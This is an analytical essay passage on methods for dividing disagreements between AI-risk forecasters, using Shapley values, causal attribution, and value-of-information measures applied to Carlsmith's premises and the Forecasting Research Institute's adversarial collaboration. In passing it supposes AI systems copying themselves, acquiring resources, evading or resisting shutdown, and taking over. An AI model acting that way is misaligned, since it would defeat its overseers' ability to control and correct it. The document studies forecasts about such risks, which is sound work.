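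How much harm it does to leave a variable out of the diagram depends on where the variable belongs in it. In *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) studied a pay gap of $7.91 an hour between American men and women, using the same diagram as Budhathoki and colleagues but data from 2015. They found that most of the gap was between men and women with the same education and occupation. Their data didn't include work experience, which might explain part of this. They argue that leaving it out doesn't bias the results, because experience probably doesn't affect education or choice of occupation.

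By the same reasoning, an analyst can leave out steps between takeoff and catastrophe, such as whether developers have time to correct a mistake, because the table for catastrophe will include their effect. But if the analyst leaves out a common cause of takeoff and alignment, its share of the credit will go to takeoff, alignment, or both.

### Changing causes before effects

Suppose the analyst does know which belief causes the other. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) proposes a way to use such causal knowledge when explaining the output of a machine learning model. The method keeps three of Shapley's axioms (efficiency, additivity and null player) and drops symmetry. Any weighted average over orders satisfies these three, so the method can give all the weight to orders in which known causes come before their effects. If the analyst knows nothing about the causes,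 every order gets the same weight and the result is the ordinary Shapley value.

Their argument against symmetry concerns inputs that carry the same information. If one input completely determines another, symmetry makes them share the credit equally, but an analyst might prefer to give it all to the cause. This would deal with the duplicate belief described earlier. If "AI research speeds up sharply" always leads to "takeoff is fast" and nothing else does, the belief about research gets all the credit that the two would otherwise split.

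Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value, but it had the largest value of any input when age, sex, race and native country had to be added before education, marital status and the other inputs. The network could predict income quite well from sex alone, because sex helps predict later variables such as occupation and hours of work.

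Quintas-Martinez and colleagues describe the same ordering for mechanisms. Under this ordering, takeoff accounts for 68% of the gap between the forecasters if it affects alignment, because it then changes first. If alignment affects takeoff, takeoff changes last and accounts for 55%. These figures are closer together than the Shapley shares of 80% and 37%, so changing causes first might make the direction of the arrow less important.

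But both figures come from starting with the optimist's views. If the pessimist adopts the optimist's views instead, again starting with the cause, takeoff gets 92% with one arrow and 18% with the other. Averaging over both starting points gives 80% and 37% again. So with only two beliefs, the rule gives the same result as Shapley's once the analyst treats the forecasters equally, and only the direction of the arrow matters.

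In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) also object that the asymmetric values can change when an analyst adds an arrow with no effect. For the original forecasters, whose beliefs about takeoff and alignment were unconnected, takeoff's share is 55% with no arrow. If the analyst draws an arrow from takeoff to alignment but fills in the table so that takeoff makes no difference to alignment, takeoff has to change first, and its share (starting from the optimist) falls to 27%. If the arrow points the other way, the share rises to 82%. The ordinary Shapley value is 55% in all three cases.

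Someone who knows the causal order may still want to use a different one. Frye and colleagues invented data on college admissions in which 62% of men and 38% of women got in, but only because more women applied to the more competitive department. To check for discrimination, they put department before gender, although gender comes first causally. Gender then added nothing. In a second set of data, men were also more likely to have unreported referrals, and gender still added something after department. Putting department first suits a court that wants to know whether gender mattered apart from applicants' choice of department, while a historian asking why fewer women got in would want gender first.

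### Setting a value instead of observing it

Heskes and colleagues keep Shapley's average over all orders, and with it the symmetry axiom, but they set each variable to its value by intervention instead of observing it. They call the results *causal Shapley values*. Like Frye and colleagues' values, these explain the output for a single case, so applying them requires a particular scenario rather than a gap between two people.

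Suppose the optimist considers a scenario with fast takeoff and hard alignment. Catastrophe is then certain, up from the optimist's usual 14%, so there are 86 percentage points to divide between takeoff and alignment. If takeoff affects alignment, setting takeoff to fast makes hard alignment 70% likely and raises the risk to 70%. Setting alignment to hard doesn't affect its cause, so a fast takeoff remains 20% likely and the risk rises only to 20%. Takeoff therefore adds 56 points if set first and 80 if set last, for an average of 68. Alignment adds 6 points if set first and 30 if set last, for an average of 18.

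| Why fast takeoff and hard alignment go together | Points from takeoff | Points from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff affects alignment | 68 | 18 |
| Alignment affects takeoff | 34.7 | 51.3 |
| A third factor affects both | 48 | 38 |

If the optimist only observed the values, takeoff would get 54.7 points under all three explanations. Learning that alignment is hard would raise the probability of fast takeoff to 46.7% under any of them. The explanations can therefore be distinguished by intervening on the values but not by observing them.

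An asymmetric value in the style of Frye and colleagues would combine observation with a fixed order, giving takeoff 56 points and alignment 30 if takeoff affects alignment. Heskes and colleagues compare asymmetric values with causal Shapley values on a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington. On one day in October 2012 and another in December, the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted about 6,200 rentals. The asymmetric values gave most of the credit to the season because it affects the temperature, while the causal Shapley values gave credit to both. Heskes and colleagues think the better explanation may depend on the context, and that asymmetric values are more appealing when events follow a clear sequence in time.

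Both methods require the user to supply at least a partial causal order, according to *shapr* (2025), which describes software for calculating both. For causal Shapley values, the user must also specify which correlated variables have a hidden common cause.

### What a variable adds to what it inherits

*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of three trains. A delay to train A delays train B, which then delays train C. B's *intrinsic* contribution is how much earlier C would have arrived if B had added no delay of its own to the delay it inherited from A. This is different from how much earlier C would have arrived if B had been on time. To measure the intrinsic contribution, Janzing and colleagues keep the way each variable responds to its causes and vary only the part that those causes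 leave undetermined.

They apply this method to uncertainty about an outcome, so it can divide the variance of the optimist's own forecast. A yes-or-no event with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which for a 14% risk is 0.120. If takeoff affects alignment, catastrophe depends on whether takeoff is fast (20% likely) and whether alignment would be hard in a fast takeoff (70% likely). Learning about takeoff first leaves an average variance of 20% × 70% × 30% = 0.042, so it removes 0.078. Learning about alignment first leaves 70% × 20% × 80% = 0.112, which learning about takeoff then removes. The average of 0.078 and 0.112 is 0.095, or 79% of the total. If alignment affects takeoff instead, takeoff gets credit only for the information it adds beyond alignment, and its contribution falls to 40%.

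The results depend on how far back the diagram goes. Janzing and colleagues imagine three authors who write a document in turn, each adding a section. Someone who didn't know about the first author would credit the second with two sections. An analyst whose diagram left out simple principles would likewise credit takeoff with the contribution of simple principles.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that there are good reasons to have several measures of causal influence, because people compare what happened with different alternatives. For example, if train B was late because it waited for train A, a passenger might still blame B for waiting.

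### Causes in the world and reasons for belief

Fire causes smoke, but a hiker who sees smoke infers that there is a fire. Forecasters can likewise reason from effect to cause, as well as from cause to effect. Applied to beliefs, "causes first" can therefore mean starting with the belief about the cause or starting with the belief that led to the other.

Suppose a fast takeoff would make alignment hard by leaving too little time. One pessimist studied the economics of AI research, came to expect a fast takeoff, and concluded that developers would run out of time to solve alignment. Another believed safety researchers who predicted that they wouldn't solve alignment in time, and concluded that takeoff would be fast. Both could end up with the probabilities in the example, 80% for a fast takeoff and 95% or 70% for hard alignment. Their beliefs about AI would then be identical, even though they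 reasoned in opposite directions between takeoff and alignment.

To follow the second pessimist's order of reasons, an analyst would use the network with the arrow from alignment to takeoff, even though causation runs the other way. If the optimist reasoned in the same direction, takeoff's Shapley share would be 37% instead of 80%. The root disagreements that Koçak and colleagues looked for also follow the order of reasons, so a root disagreement could be about an effect rather than its cause.

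Beliefs can also have a common cause that isn't a belief about AI. If the pessimist took both views from one trusted author and the optimist took both from another, the gap is due to whom they trust, which a diagram of how AI might cause a catastrophe would not include.

The argument for using causal order is that the forecasters disagree about AI, which is what the network models. If the order of reasons determined the shares, two pessimists with identical beliefs could have their disagreements with the same optimist divided differently just because they had read things in a different order. People also often can't remember what convinced them, or they adopt several beliefs at once from the same book. And if the pessimist reasoned from takeoff to alignment while the optimist reasoned from alignment to takeoff, there is no single order of reasons to use for the gap between them, whereas the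 world has one causal structure even if the forecasters are unsure what it is.

The case for using the order of reasons is that a disagreement is a fact about people, whose present opinions can be caused by what they have read and heard but not by the speed of a takeoff that hasn't happened yet. The order of reasons also matters to anyone trying to change a forecaster's mind. The second pessimist might accept an economist's argument that takeoff will be slow and still trust the safety researchers, deciding that the researchers must have had some other reason to expect failure. The first pessimist would probably become less worried about both takeoff and alignment, because their worry about alignment came from their view of takeoff.

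The better reading depends on what the listener wants to know. A policymaker asking how differently the forecasters expect AI to develop needs the causal reading, as does anyone who wants to compare many forecasters using one diagram. Someone planning a debate between two people needs their reasons, and has to ask for them because their probabilities don't include them. Existing diagrams sometimes mix the two readings. At least one of MTAIR's arrows runs from an effect to its cause, so an analyst would have to check every arrow around takeoff before using them to decide what changes first.

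## Asking which answers would change people's minds

A funder who wants the pessimist and the optimist to agree may only need to know which findings would change each forecaster's mind, and whether those findings would bring the two closer together. The funder can then choose which research to pay for without first deciding how to divide the 36-point interaction among the causes of the disagreement.

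The Forecasting Research Institute has developed two measures for this purpose. The *value of information* (VOI) of a question is how much someone can expect the answer to change their forecast. The *value of discrimination* (VOD) is how much we can expect the answer to shrink or widen the gap between two people's forecasts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, applies both measures to a group of forecasters who disagreed about AI. It appeared as a report in 2024 and in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

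### Value of information

One of their examples is Alice, who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, in which case her estimate would rise to 28%. These figures determine what she should think if it doesn't happen:

(20% − 35% × 28%) / 65% = 15.7%.

The average change in Alice's estimate is useless as a measure because it is always zero. She has a 35% chance of going up by 8 points and a 65% chance of going down by 4.3, and these cancel out. If she expected the news to make her more worried on balance, she should be more worried already. One sceptic in the study multiplied their own forecast by ten for this reason, after noticing that they saw about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upwards.

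VOI instead measures the size of the changes, whichever way they go. If U is the catastrophe and C is a "yes" to the question,

VOI = P(C) × KL[P(U | C) ‖ P(U)] + P(not C) × KL[P(U | not C) ‖ P(U)].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a yes-or-no event whose probability changes from r to q, it is

KL(q ‖ r) = q log(q/r) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − r)],

with logarithms to base 10. For Alice it is 0.00797 if the answer is yes and 0.00267 if it is no, so

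VOI = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045.

This is how much Alice can expect her logarithmic score to improve. The logarithmic score is a standard way to grade forecasts, based on the logarithm of the probability someone gave to what happened. She could expect to gain at most 0.217, by learning for certain whether there will be a catastrophe. The expected gain from the question about self-copying AI is 2.1% of that maximum.

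Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a change from 15% to 18%. The formula only partly reflects this view, since it still gives the change from 15% to 18% a divergence nearly nine times as large. But when each change is measured as a percentage of that person's maximum VOI, the change from 0.1% to 0.2% is about six times as large. The choice between VOI and this percentage therefore matters a lot when comparing sceptics with people who are worried.

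### Value of discrimination

To measure the disagreement D between two people, the institute calculates the divergence in both directions and adds the results. If their probabilities are a and b, this simplifies to

D = (a − b) × (log-odds of a − log-odds of b).

VOD is the disagreement now minus the disagreement we can expect once they know the answer:

VOD = D now − [p × D if yes + (1 − p) × D if no].

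The two people may disagree about how likely a "yes" is, so the institute computes p from a compromise, the square root of the product of their odds. A question with a positive VOD is a *convergent crux*, because the answer should bring the two closer, and one with a negative VOD is a *divergent crux*.

We can apply both measures to the original pessimist and optimist, who treat takeoff and alignment as unrelated and think a catastrophe needs both a fast takeoff and hard alignment. If they learned that takeoff will be fast, the pessimist's risk estimate would be 90% and the optimist's would be 30%. If they learned that it will be slow, both estimates would be zero. The pessimist puts the odds of a fast takeoff at 4 to 1 and the optimist puts them at 1 to 4, so p is 50%. The table gives each measure as a percentage of its maximum.

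| What they learn | VOI for the pessimist | VOI for the optimist | VOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff speed | 56% | 46% | 63% |
| Alignment difficulty | 24% | 34% | 55% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The takeoff question has the higher VOI for both forecasters, and answering it would also do more to bring their forecasts together. But the two questions' VOI percentages add up to less than 100%, and their VOD percentages add up to more.

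### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were sceptical about AI risk and eleven were concerned about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view.

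The participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive would probably not count. One concerned participant cut their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to such outcomes.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
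| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments or the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap.

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions that might change people's minds, nearly all about events by 2030. The organisers turned the best into 33 "flash" questions, on which participants spent about ten minutes each, and four longer questions, on which they spent about an hour each. For every question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and what their risk estimate would be if that happened. The organisers calculated the estimate for a "no" in the same way as for Alice.

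Each group's most informative question about events by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk at 5% or more in 2030, and it was worth 1.15% of the maximum value of information (VOI) for the median sceptic. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their own estimates had halved. It was worth 2.43% of the maximum VOI for that group, but such news would not change the median sceptic's estimate at all.

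These medians understate how much individuals expected to learn, because the most informative question differed between participants. Each person's most informative question had a median value of 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. As an example of the first figure, suppose someone estimates the risk at 25% and gives a question a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower their estimate to about 6%, and a "no" would raise it to about 30%.

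### The strongest convergent crux

The question about autonomous replication did the most to bring the groups together. It asked whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. This was the most convergent question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

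For the pair with the median result, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael, the figures were as follows.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Risk estimate after a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk estimate after a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The compromise probability of a "yes" is 22%, and the VOD is 5.35% of its maximum. Applied to the 22.7-point gap between them, that percentage gives the study's headline result, a reduction of about 1.2 points. (Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 1.0 point.)

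Blake and Yael would both become more worried after a "yes" and less worried after a "no", but Blake's estimate would barely move. Most of the expected convergence comes from the chance that evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes less worried.

But Yael has no reason to expect this convergence. People can't expect their own estimates to fall on average, and Blake's estimate hardly changes, so the expected gap stays at 22.7 points under Yael's probabilities. Under Blake's, it falls to 20.9. The VOD is positive only because the compromise probability of a "yes" is lower than Yael's.

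The same arithmetic explains the strongest divergent crux, which was whether the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Riley, who was concerned, gave this a 20% chance and would find it reassuring. Claire, a sceptic, gave it a 1% chance and wouldn't react. The compromise between them is about 5%, which makes the reassuring outcome less likely than Riley thinks, so we should expect Riley's estimate to rise and the gap to grow from 30 points to about 33.

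VOI depends heavily on whose probabilities we use, so Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each group would learn if the other group were right about the chance of a "yes". For the question on autonomous replication, the median sceptic's VOI is more than 100 times larger with the concerned group's probabilities than with the sceptics' own.

A definite "no" to this question can't come before its deadline at the end of 2030, which is still more than four years away, though a "yes" could come at any time. For a "yes", the evaluators have to conclude that an AI has all three abilities in realistic conditions, so merely breaking out of a test environment wouldn't be enough.

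### Economic growth and other stand-ins for takeoff speed

None of the questions was directly about takeoff speed, but two were about economic growth. One was whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year between 2023 and 2030. The median participant in each group would learn nothing from the answer. Some participants pointed out that the economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s without AI.

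The other was whether world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in any year up to 2070. This question had the highest VOI of any for the concerned group, at 8.9% of the maximum, but only 0.02% for the median sceptic. It was also a divergent crux, with a VOD of −5.3%. The median probability of such growth was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics, and every sceptic gave it a lower chance than every concerned participant.

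Yet the participants disagreed about whether this growth would be good or bad news. Ten would raise their risk estimates, eight would lower them and four would leave them unchanged. In the concerned group, six would find the growth reassuring and five would not. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought AI that useful would soon be dangerous. A question can therefore have a high VOI in a group even if the answer would move its members in opposite directions.

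Economic growth only partly indicates takeoff speed. An economy growing at 15% a year doubles in about five years, and growth at that rate could occur early in either a slow or a fast takeoff, as Christiano defines them.

A flash question came closer to the feedback loop behind arguments for a fast takeoff. The question was whether the computing power needed to match the best AI performance in some major field would fall a hundredfold within a month by 2030. Nearly everyone would find this worrying, because it would suggest that AI had learned to improve itself. The concerned median was 15% and the sceptical median 2%, but the VOD was only 1.4% of the maximum. This low VOD is only weak evidence that takeoff isn't a source of disagreement, because a fast takeoff could easily begin after 2030.

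Participants' longer-term forecasts suggest that takeoff speed matters more than these scores imply. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics evidently expect a very long gap between AI that can do most mental work and AI that dominates the world. They mentioned tasks that would still need people, slow progress in robotics, and the possibility that society would choose not to deploy powerful AI. Rosenberg and colleagues list this difference in timing among the main drivers of the disagreement, but they didn't ask for risk estimates conditional on the dates, so they have no VOI or VOD for it.

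### All else equal, or all things considered

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for their probability of catastrophe "conditional on this question resolving positively", and acknowledge that this can be read in two ways. On the all-else-equal reading, participants should imagine that only the event in the question changes, and estimate its effect. On the all-things-considered reading, they should also consider what the event would reveal about the world in 2030.

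New AI regulations might make people safer, all else equal. But governments might pass them only after something alarming happens, so news of the regulations could still be a reason to worry. A participant who took the question to be about the regulations' effect would lower their estimate of the risk, and one who took it to be about the news might raise it, even if the two had the same beliefs.

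Most participants seem to have used the all-things-considered reading, which treats the answer as an observation rather than an intervention. A high VOI therefore doesn't show that bringing about the event would change the risk. For example, the concerned group would learn more from alignment researchers changing their minds than from almost anything else, presumably because participants assumed that the researchers would have a good reason. But paying those researchers to announce lower estimates wouldn't make AI any safer.

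The same applies to the question on autonomous replication. Some concerned participants would become more worried after a "yes" because it would mean that powerful AI was coming sooner. Others would be reassured that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time. Each estimate combines several beliefs about what else would be true, so the value of information can't be credited to replication alone.

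People may also imagine different events when they answer the same question. If forecasters are asked to suppose that an AI resists being shut down, a worried one might picture it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might picture a harmless glitch that technically counts. They would then give different estimates, even if they would react the same way to any particular incident.

### Why the figures do not add up

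Nobody should add the VOIs or VODs of different questions together, because the questions can overlap. Participants in the study answered the question about autonomous replication twice, with slightly different wording, once as a flash question and once at length. The two versions had median VODs of 5.7% and 5.4%. Adding them would suggest that the answer could remove about 11% of the disagreement, but people who had learned one answer would learn almost nothing new from the other.

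Two questions can also have no value on their own even though answering both would settle the matter. Suppose there will be a catastrophe if exactly one of two rival countries builds superintelligence, because it will attack the other. If both build it, they deter each other, and if neither does, there is no danger. Each has an independent 50% chance of success, so the risk is 50%. Learning whether one particular country will succeed leaves the risk at 50% whatever the answer, so each question has a VOI of zero. But anyone who learned both answers would know for certain whether there will be a catastrophe.

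The VOI of two questions together equals the VOI of one plus the extra VOI of the second for someone who already knows the first answer. These amounts depend on which question comes first, so an analyst who wanted a single figure for each question would need a rule such as Shapley's, which averages each question's contribution over the possible orders. The analyst would also need risk estimates for every combination of answers.

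Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask for forecasts conditional on several answers at once, so they say they don't know how the questions interact. This weakens one of their main conclusions, that the short-term questions they examined leave most of the disagreement about the risk by 2100 unexplained. They showed that no single question would close much of the gap for the typical pair. A dozen answers together might close much more of it than their separate scores suggest, or hardly more than the best single answer would.

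They also suggest that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would greatly reduce the disagreement, or they would already disagree less. But one of their own invented examples is an exception. In it, two people put the risk at 1% and 40%, and both would say 90% if AI transformed the economy by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. The two disagree only because one thinks that transformation is 1% likely and the other 44%, so learning whether it happened would remove nearly all of their disagreement.

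### Looking for better questions

If no question on the list closes much of the gap, the list may be missing more informative questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way of finding such questions. They interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would significantly change that estimate. Interviewees could make one event conditional on another, which produced a branching tree, a simplified kind of Bayesian network. The researchers turned the events into 75 precise questions.

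Eight superforecasters then gave the estimates needed to calculate VOI. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the new questions with the 10 AI questions that had the most forecasters on two public forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10 popular questions. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025, so chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference). Among questions about 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that result wasn't statistically significant.

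The best new question was about AI causing large-scale deaths and people failing to respond effectively. Its VOI averaged 6.3% of the maximum, compared with 0.3% for the best popular question.

Only eight people rated the questions, so the true ratio could be quite different from nine. The raters were also relatively sceptical about AI risk, so the result doesn't show which questions would be most informative to people who are worried. The comparison was also easy to win, because nobody had chosen the popular questions from forecasting sites for what they might reveal about extinction. The study still suggests that asking people what would change their minds produces better questions than picking popular ones, though doing so took more than 20 long interviews.

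### Future learning and present disagreement

One objection is that VOI concerns what people will learn, whereas the original problem was to explain why they disagree now. Suppose the pessimist is certain that takeoff will be fast and the optimist is certain that it will be slow, while both give hard alignment a probability of 50%. Their risk estimates are 50% and 0%, and takeoff accounts for the whole gap. Yet the VOI of takeoff is zero for both, because each is already sure of the answer.

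When Omar shared Ruth's 80% probability of a fast takeoff, takeoff explained none of the gap between them, but both could still expect to learn a lot from finding out whether it would be fast.

This objection largely doesn't apply to VOD. If the pessimist and the optimist in the first example were 99% sure instead of certain, the compromise probability of a fast takeoff would be 50%. They would agree completely after either answer, so takeoff's VOD would be 100% of its maximum. When Ruth and Omar agree about takeoff, the expected gap between them stays at exactly 13.2 points after they learn the answer.

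VOD can exactly match a Shapley value. For the original pessimist and optimist, suppose we measure disagreement in percentage points and use the plain average of their probabilities as the compromise. Learning about takeoff should then close 36 of their 66 points, and learning about alignment should close 30, the same as the Shapley values. The results match because both calculations multiply the difference between the forecasters' probabilities for an answer by the answer's average effect on their risk estimates. The institute's version gives different figures because it uses logarithms and a different compromise.

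A harder problem is that VOI and VOD apply only to questions that will have an answer. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that no forecasting question addressed directly. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct. They also disagreed about whether extinction or survival requires a long chain of events. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everyone or that humans will survive alongside something smarter.

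The groups also differed in how far they trusted theoretical arguments with several steps. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study questioned whether this is a difference in worldview. One asked whether the concerned group trusts such arguments in general or only about AI, which might be special pleading. Another thought the difference came from the positions themselves, because people who expect a break with the past have to argue for one, while people who expect the future to resemble the past can point to the past as evidence.

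Even when a question has a clear answer, people may not know how that answer would change their minds. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on a question about two AI disasters of increasing severity, their median risk estimate given a "yes" was 37%. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%, lower than their estimate without any disaster. Concerned participants also often said that particular AI policies would barely affect their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of the political response to AI.

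The institute has since studied present disagreement more directly by dividing the variance of experts' forecasts in its 2026 survey on the economic effects of AI. The answers to most of the 2023 questions are due by the end of 2030, when researchers can check whether the participants change their minds as they predicted.

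## How far the methods differ on published estimates

The pessimist and the optimist are invented, so their numbers might exaggerate how much the choice of method matters. Published estimates offer a check. Open Philanthropy asked twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report for their own probabilities for his six premises, and nine gave all six.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave the most pessimistic answers, which multiply to 43.5%. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, gave answers that multiply to 0.4%. The philosopher David Thorstad's product is far lower, but he gave two of the premises 0.1% and 0.5%, which would outweigh everything else in a comparison. Comparing Kokotajlo with Garfinkel is a better test, with a gap of 43.1 percentage points to divide.

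### Six premises, one at a time

Let aᵢ be Garfinkel's probability for premise *i* and bᵢ be Kokotajlo's. Let L be the product of Garfinkel's six figures and H the product of Kokotajlo's. If Garfinkel adopts Kokotajlo's view of one premise, its share of the gap is

changed first: L(bᵢ/aᵢ − 1) / (H − L)

changed last: H(1 − aᵢ/bᵢ) / (H − L)

on the logarithm of risk: ln(bᵢ/aᵢ) / ln(H/L).

The probabilities in the table are the reviewers' own. The shares are new arithmetic, which neither reviewer has endorsed.

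| Premise | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Changed first | Changed last | Log scale | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building the AI is feasible | 30% | 77% | 1.5% | 62% | 20% | 21% |
| 2. Incentives are strong | 80% | 90% | 0.1% | 11% | 3% | 3% |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 15% | 75% | 3.8% | 81% | 34% | 30% |
| 4. AI does great damage | 50% | 90% | 0.8% | 45% | 13% | 14% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 30% | 95% | 2.0% | 69% | 25% | 24% |
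| 6. That is a catastrophe | 75% | 98% | 0.3% | 24% | 6% | 7% |

Alignment's share runs from 4% to 81%, a wider range than takeoff's 27% to 82% in the invented example, because Carlsmith's estimate is the product of six numbers instead of two. If Garfinkel adopts only Kokotajlo's figure for alignment, his estimate rises by only 1.6 points, since his figures for the other five premises are low. If he adopts it last, after Kokotajlo's high figures for the other five, it adds 34.8 points. The six shares add up to 8% if each premise changes first and 291% if each changes last.

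The ranking is much steadier. Alignment comes first in every column, followed by loss of power and feasibility. Going from 15% to 75% on alignment multiplies the risk by 5, while going from 30% to 95% on loss of power multiplies it by only 3.2, even though the second gap is larger in percentage points. Whatever values the other premises have, adopting Kokotajlo's view of the premise with the larger ratio raises the risk more. The ranking would therefore be the same on the logarithm of the odds or of survival, or on any other scale where a higher risk gets a higher score.

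Garfinkel reached the same conclusion about his disagreement with Carlsmith. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's reviewer questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he said that premise 3 appeared to be the most important point of disagreement. Their estimates differ by a factor of 2.7 on that premise, 2.2 on feasibility and less on the rest.

However, the ranking depends on treating every premise alike. An analyst who preferred causal order might change the premises in the order Carlsmith lists them, since each roughly creates the conditions for the next. If the changes start from Garfinkel's estimates, loss of power accounts for 53% of the gap and alignment for 11%. If they start from Kokotajlo's, feasibility accounts for 62%, alignment for 28% and loss of power for 3%. Averaging the two starting points puts feasibility first with 32% and alignment third with 19%. With two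 beliefs this average was the same as the Shapley value, but with six it isn't.

### Merging the premises

Carlsmith's argument has six steps, but it can be divided in other ways. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, the article that introduced the 2023 Analytica model, lists seven conditions in its summary, because it separates building and deploying misaligned AI from the damage that follows. Garfinkel would have preferred five steps, and Soares gave only three numbers. Garfinkel found premises 4 and 5 hard to judge separately, since a trillion dollars of damage could range from a financial crash to a pandemic, and he wanted to estimate the loss of power directly.

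Carlsmith accepts that long lists of premises can mislead people. But he adds, in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that leaving a claim undivided can hide how many conditions it depends on. An appendix to his report restates the argument with fewer premises.

The 2023 modellers also suggested a three-step version, which combines premises 1 and 2 into "advanced AI is built", keeps premise 3 as it is, and combines premises 4 to 6 into "takeover follows". Multiplying the estimates within each group gives 24%, 15% and 11% for Garfinkel, and 69%, 75% and 84% for Kokotajlo. Their totals and the gap between them stay the same. There are now six possible orders for replacing Garfinkel's estimates with Kokotajlo's one step at a time.

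| Order of changes | Points from AI being built | Points from alignment | Points from takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built, alignment, takeover | 0.8 | 4.7 | 37.7 |
| Built, takeover, alignment | 0.8 | 34.8 | 7.5 |
| Alignment, built, takeover | 3.8 | 1.6 | 37.7 |
| Alignment, takeover, built | 28.5 | 1.6 | 13.1 |
| Takeover, built, alignment | 5.7 | 34.8 | 2.6 |
| Takeover, alignment, built | 28.5 | 12.1 | 2.6 |
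| Average (Shapley value) | 11.3 | 14.9 | 16.9 |
| Shapley share | 26% | 35% | 39% |

Takeover is now the largest disagreement and alignment has dropped to second, although neither reviewer has changed any belief.

| Alignment's result | Six premises | Three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Share if changed first | 4% | 4% |
| Share if changed last | 81% | 81% |
| Share on the log scale | 34% | 34% |
| Shapley share | 30% | 35% |
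| Rank | 1st of 6 | 2nd of 3 |

Alignment's range stays the same because the effect of changing it first or last depends only on the combined effect of everything else, however the analyst divides that up. Its rank falls because the takeover group multiplies the risk by 7.4, more than alignment's 5, although none of the group's three members exceeds 5 alone. Merging only premises 4 and 5, as Garfinkel wanted, is enough to lower alignment's rank, because the merged premise multiplies the risk by 5.7 and has a Shapley share of 34%, against 32% for alignment.

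An extreme case shows why merging other premises raises alignment's Shapley share. Suppose one person gives all six premises 0% and another gives them all 100%. If we switch the premises from 0% to 100% one at a time, the risk stays at zero until the last switch, which raises it to 100%. Each premise comes last in a sixth of the orders, so each gets a share of 1/6. If an analyst merges five of the premises, only two contributors remain. Each comes last in half of the orders, so the unmerged premise's share rises from 1/6 to 1/2.

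The log scale avoids this. If the doubter gives each premise 1% instead of zero, the unmerged premise has a share of 1/6 both before and after the merger, and the merged one has 5/6. On this scale, a group's share is always the sum of its members' shares. That is a good reason to use it for a chain of premises like Carlsmith's, whose length is partly a matter of taste. However, it still can't handle an estimate of zero.

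Adding premises that nobody disputes does not change the shares. A commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* noted that someone could invent dozens of extra conditions, such as the universe not collapsing first. Ten of these at 99% each would cut everyone's total by about a tenth. But if Garfinkel and Kokotajlo both gave them 99%, the gap and every part of it would shrink in proportion, so the percentages in the table would stay the same.

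### Totals that don't match the premises

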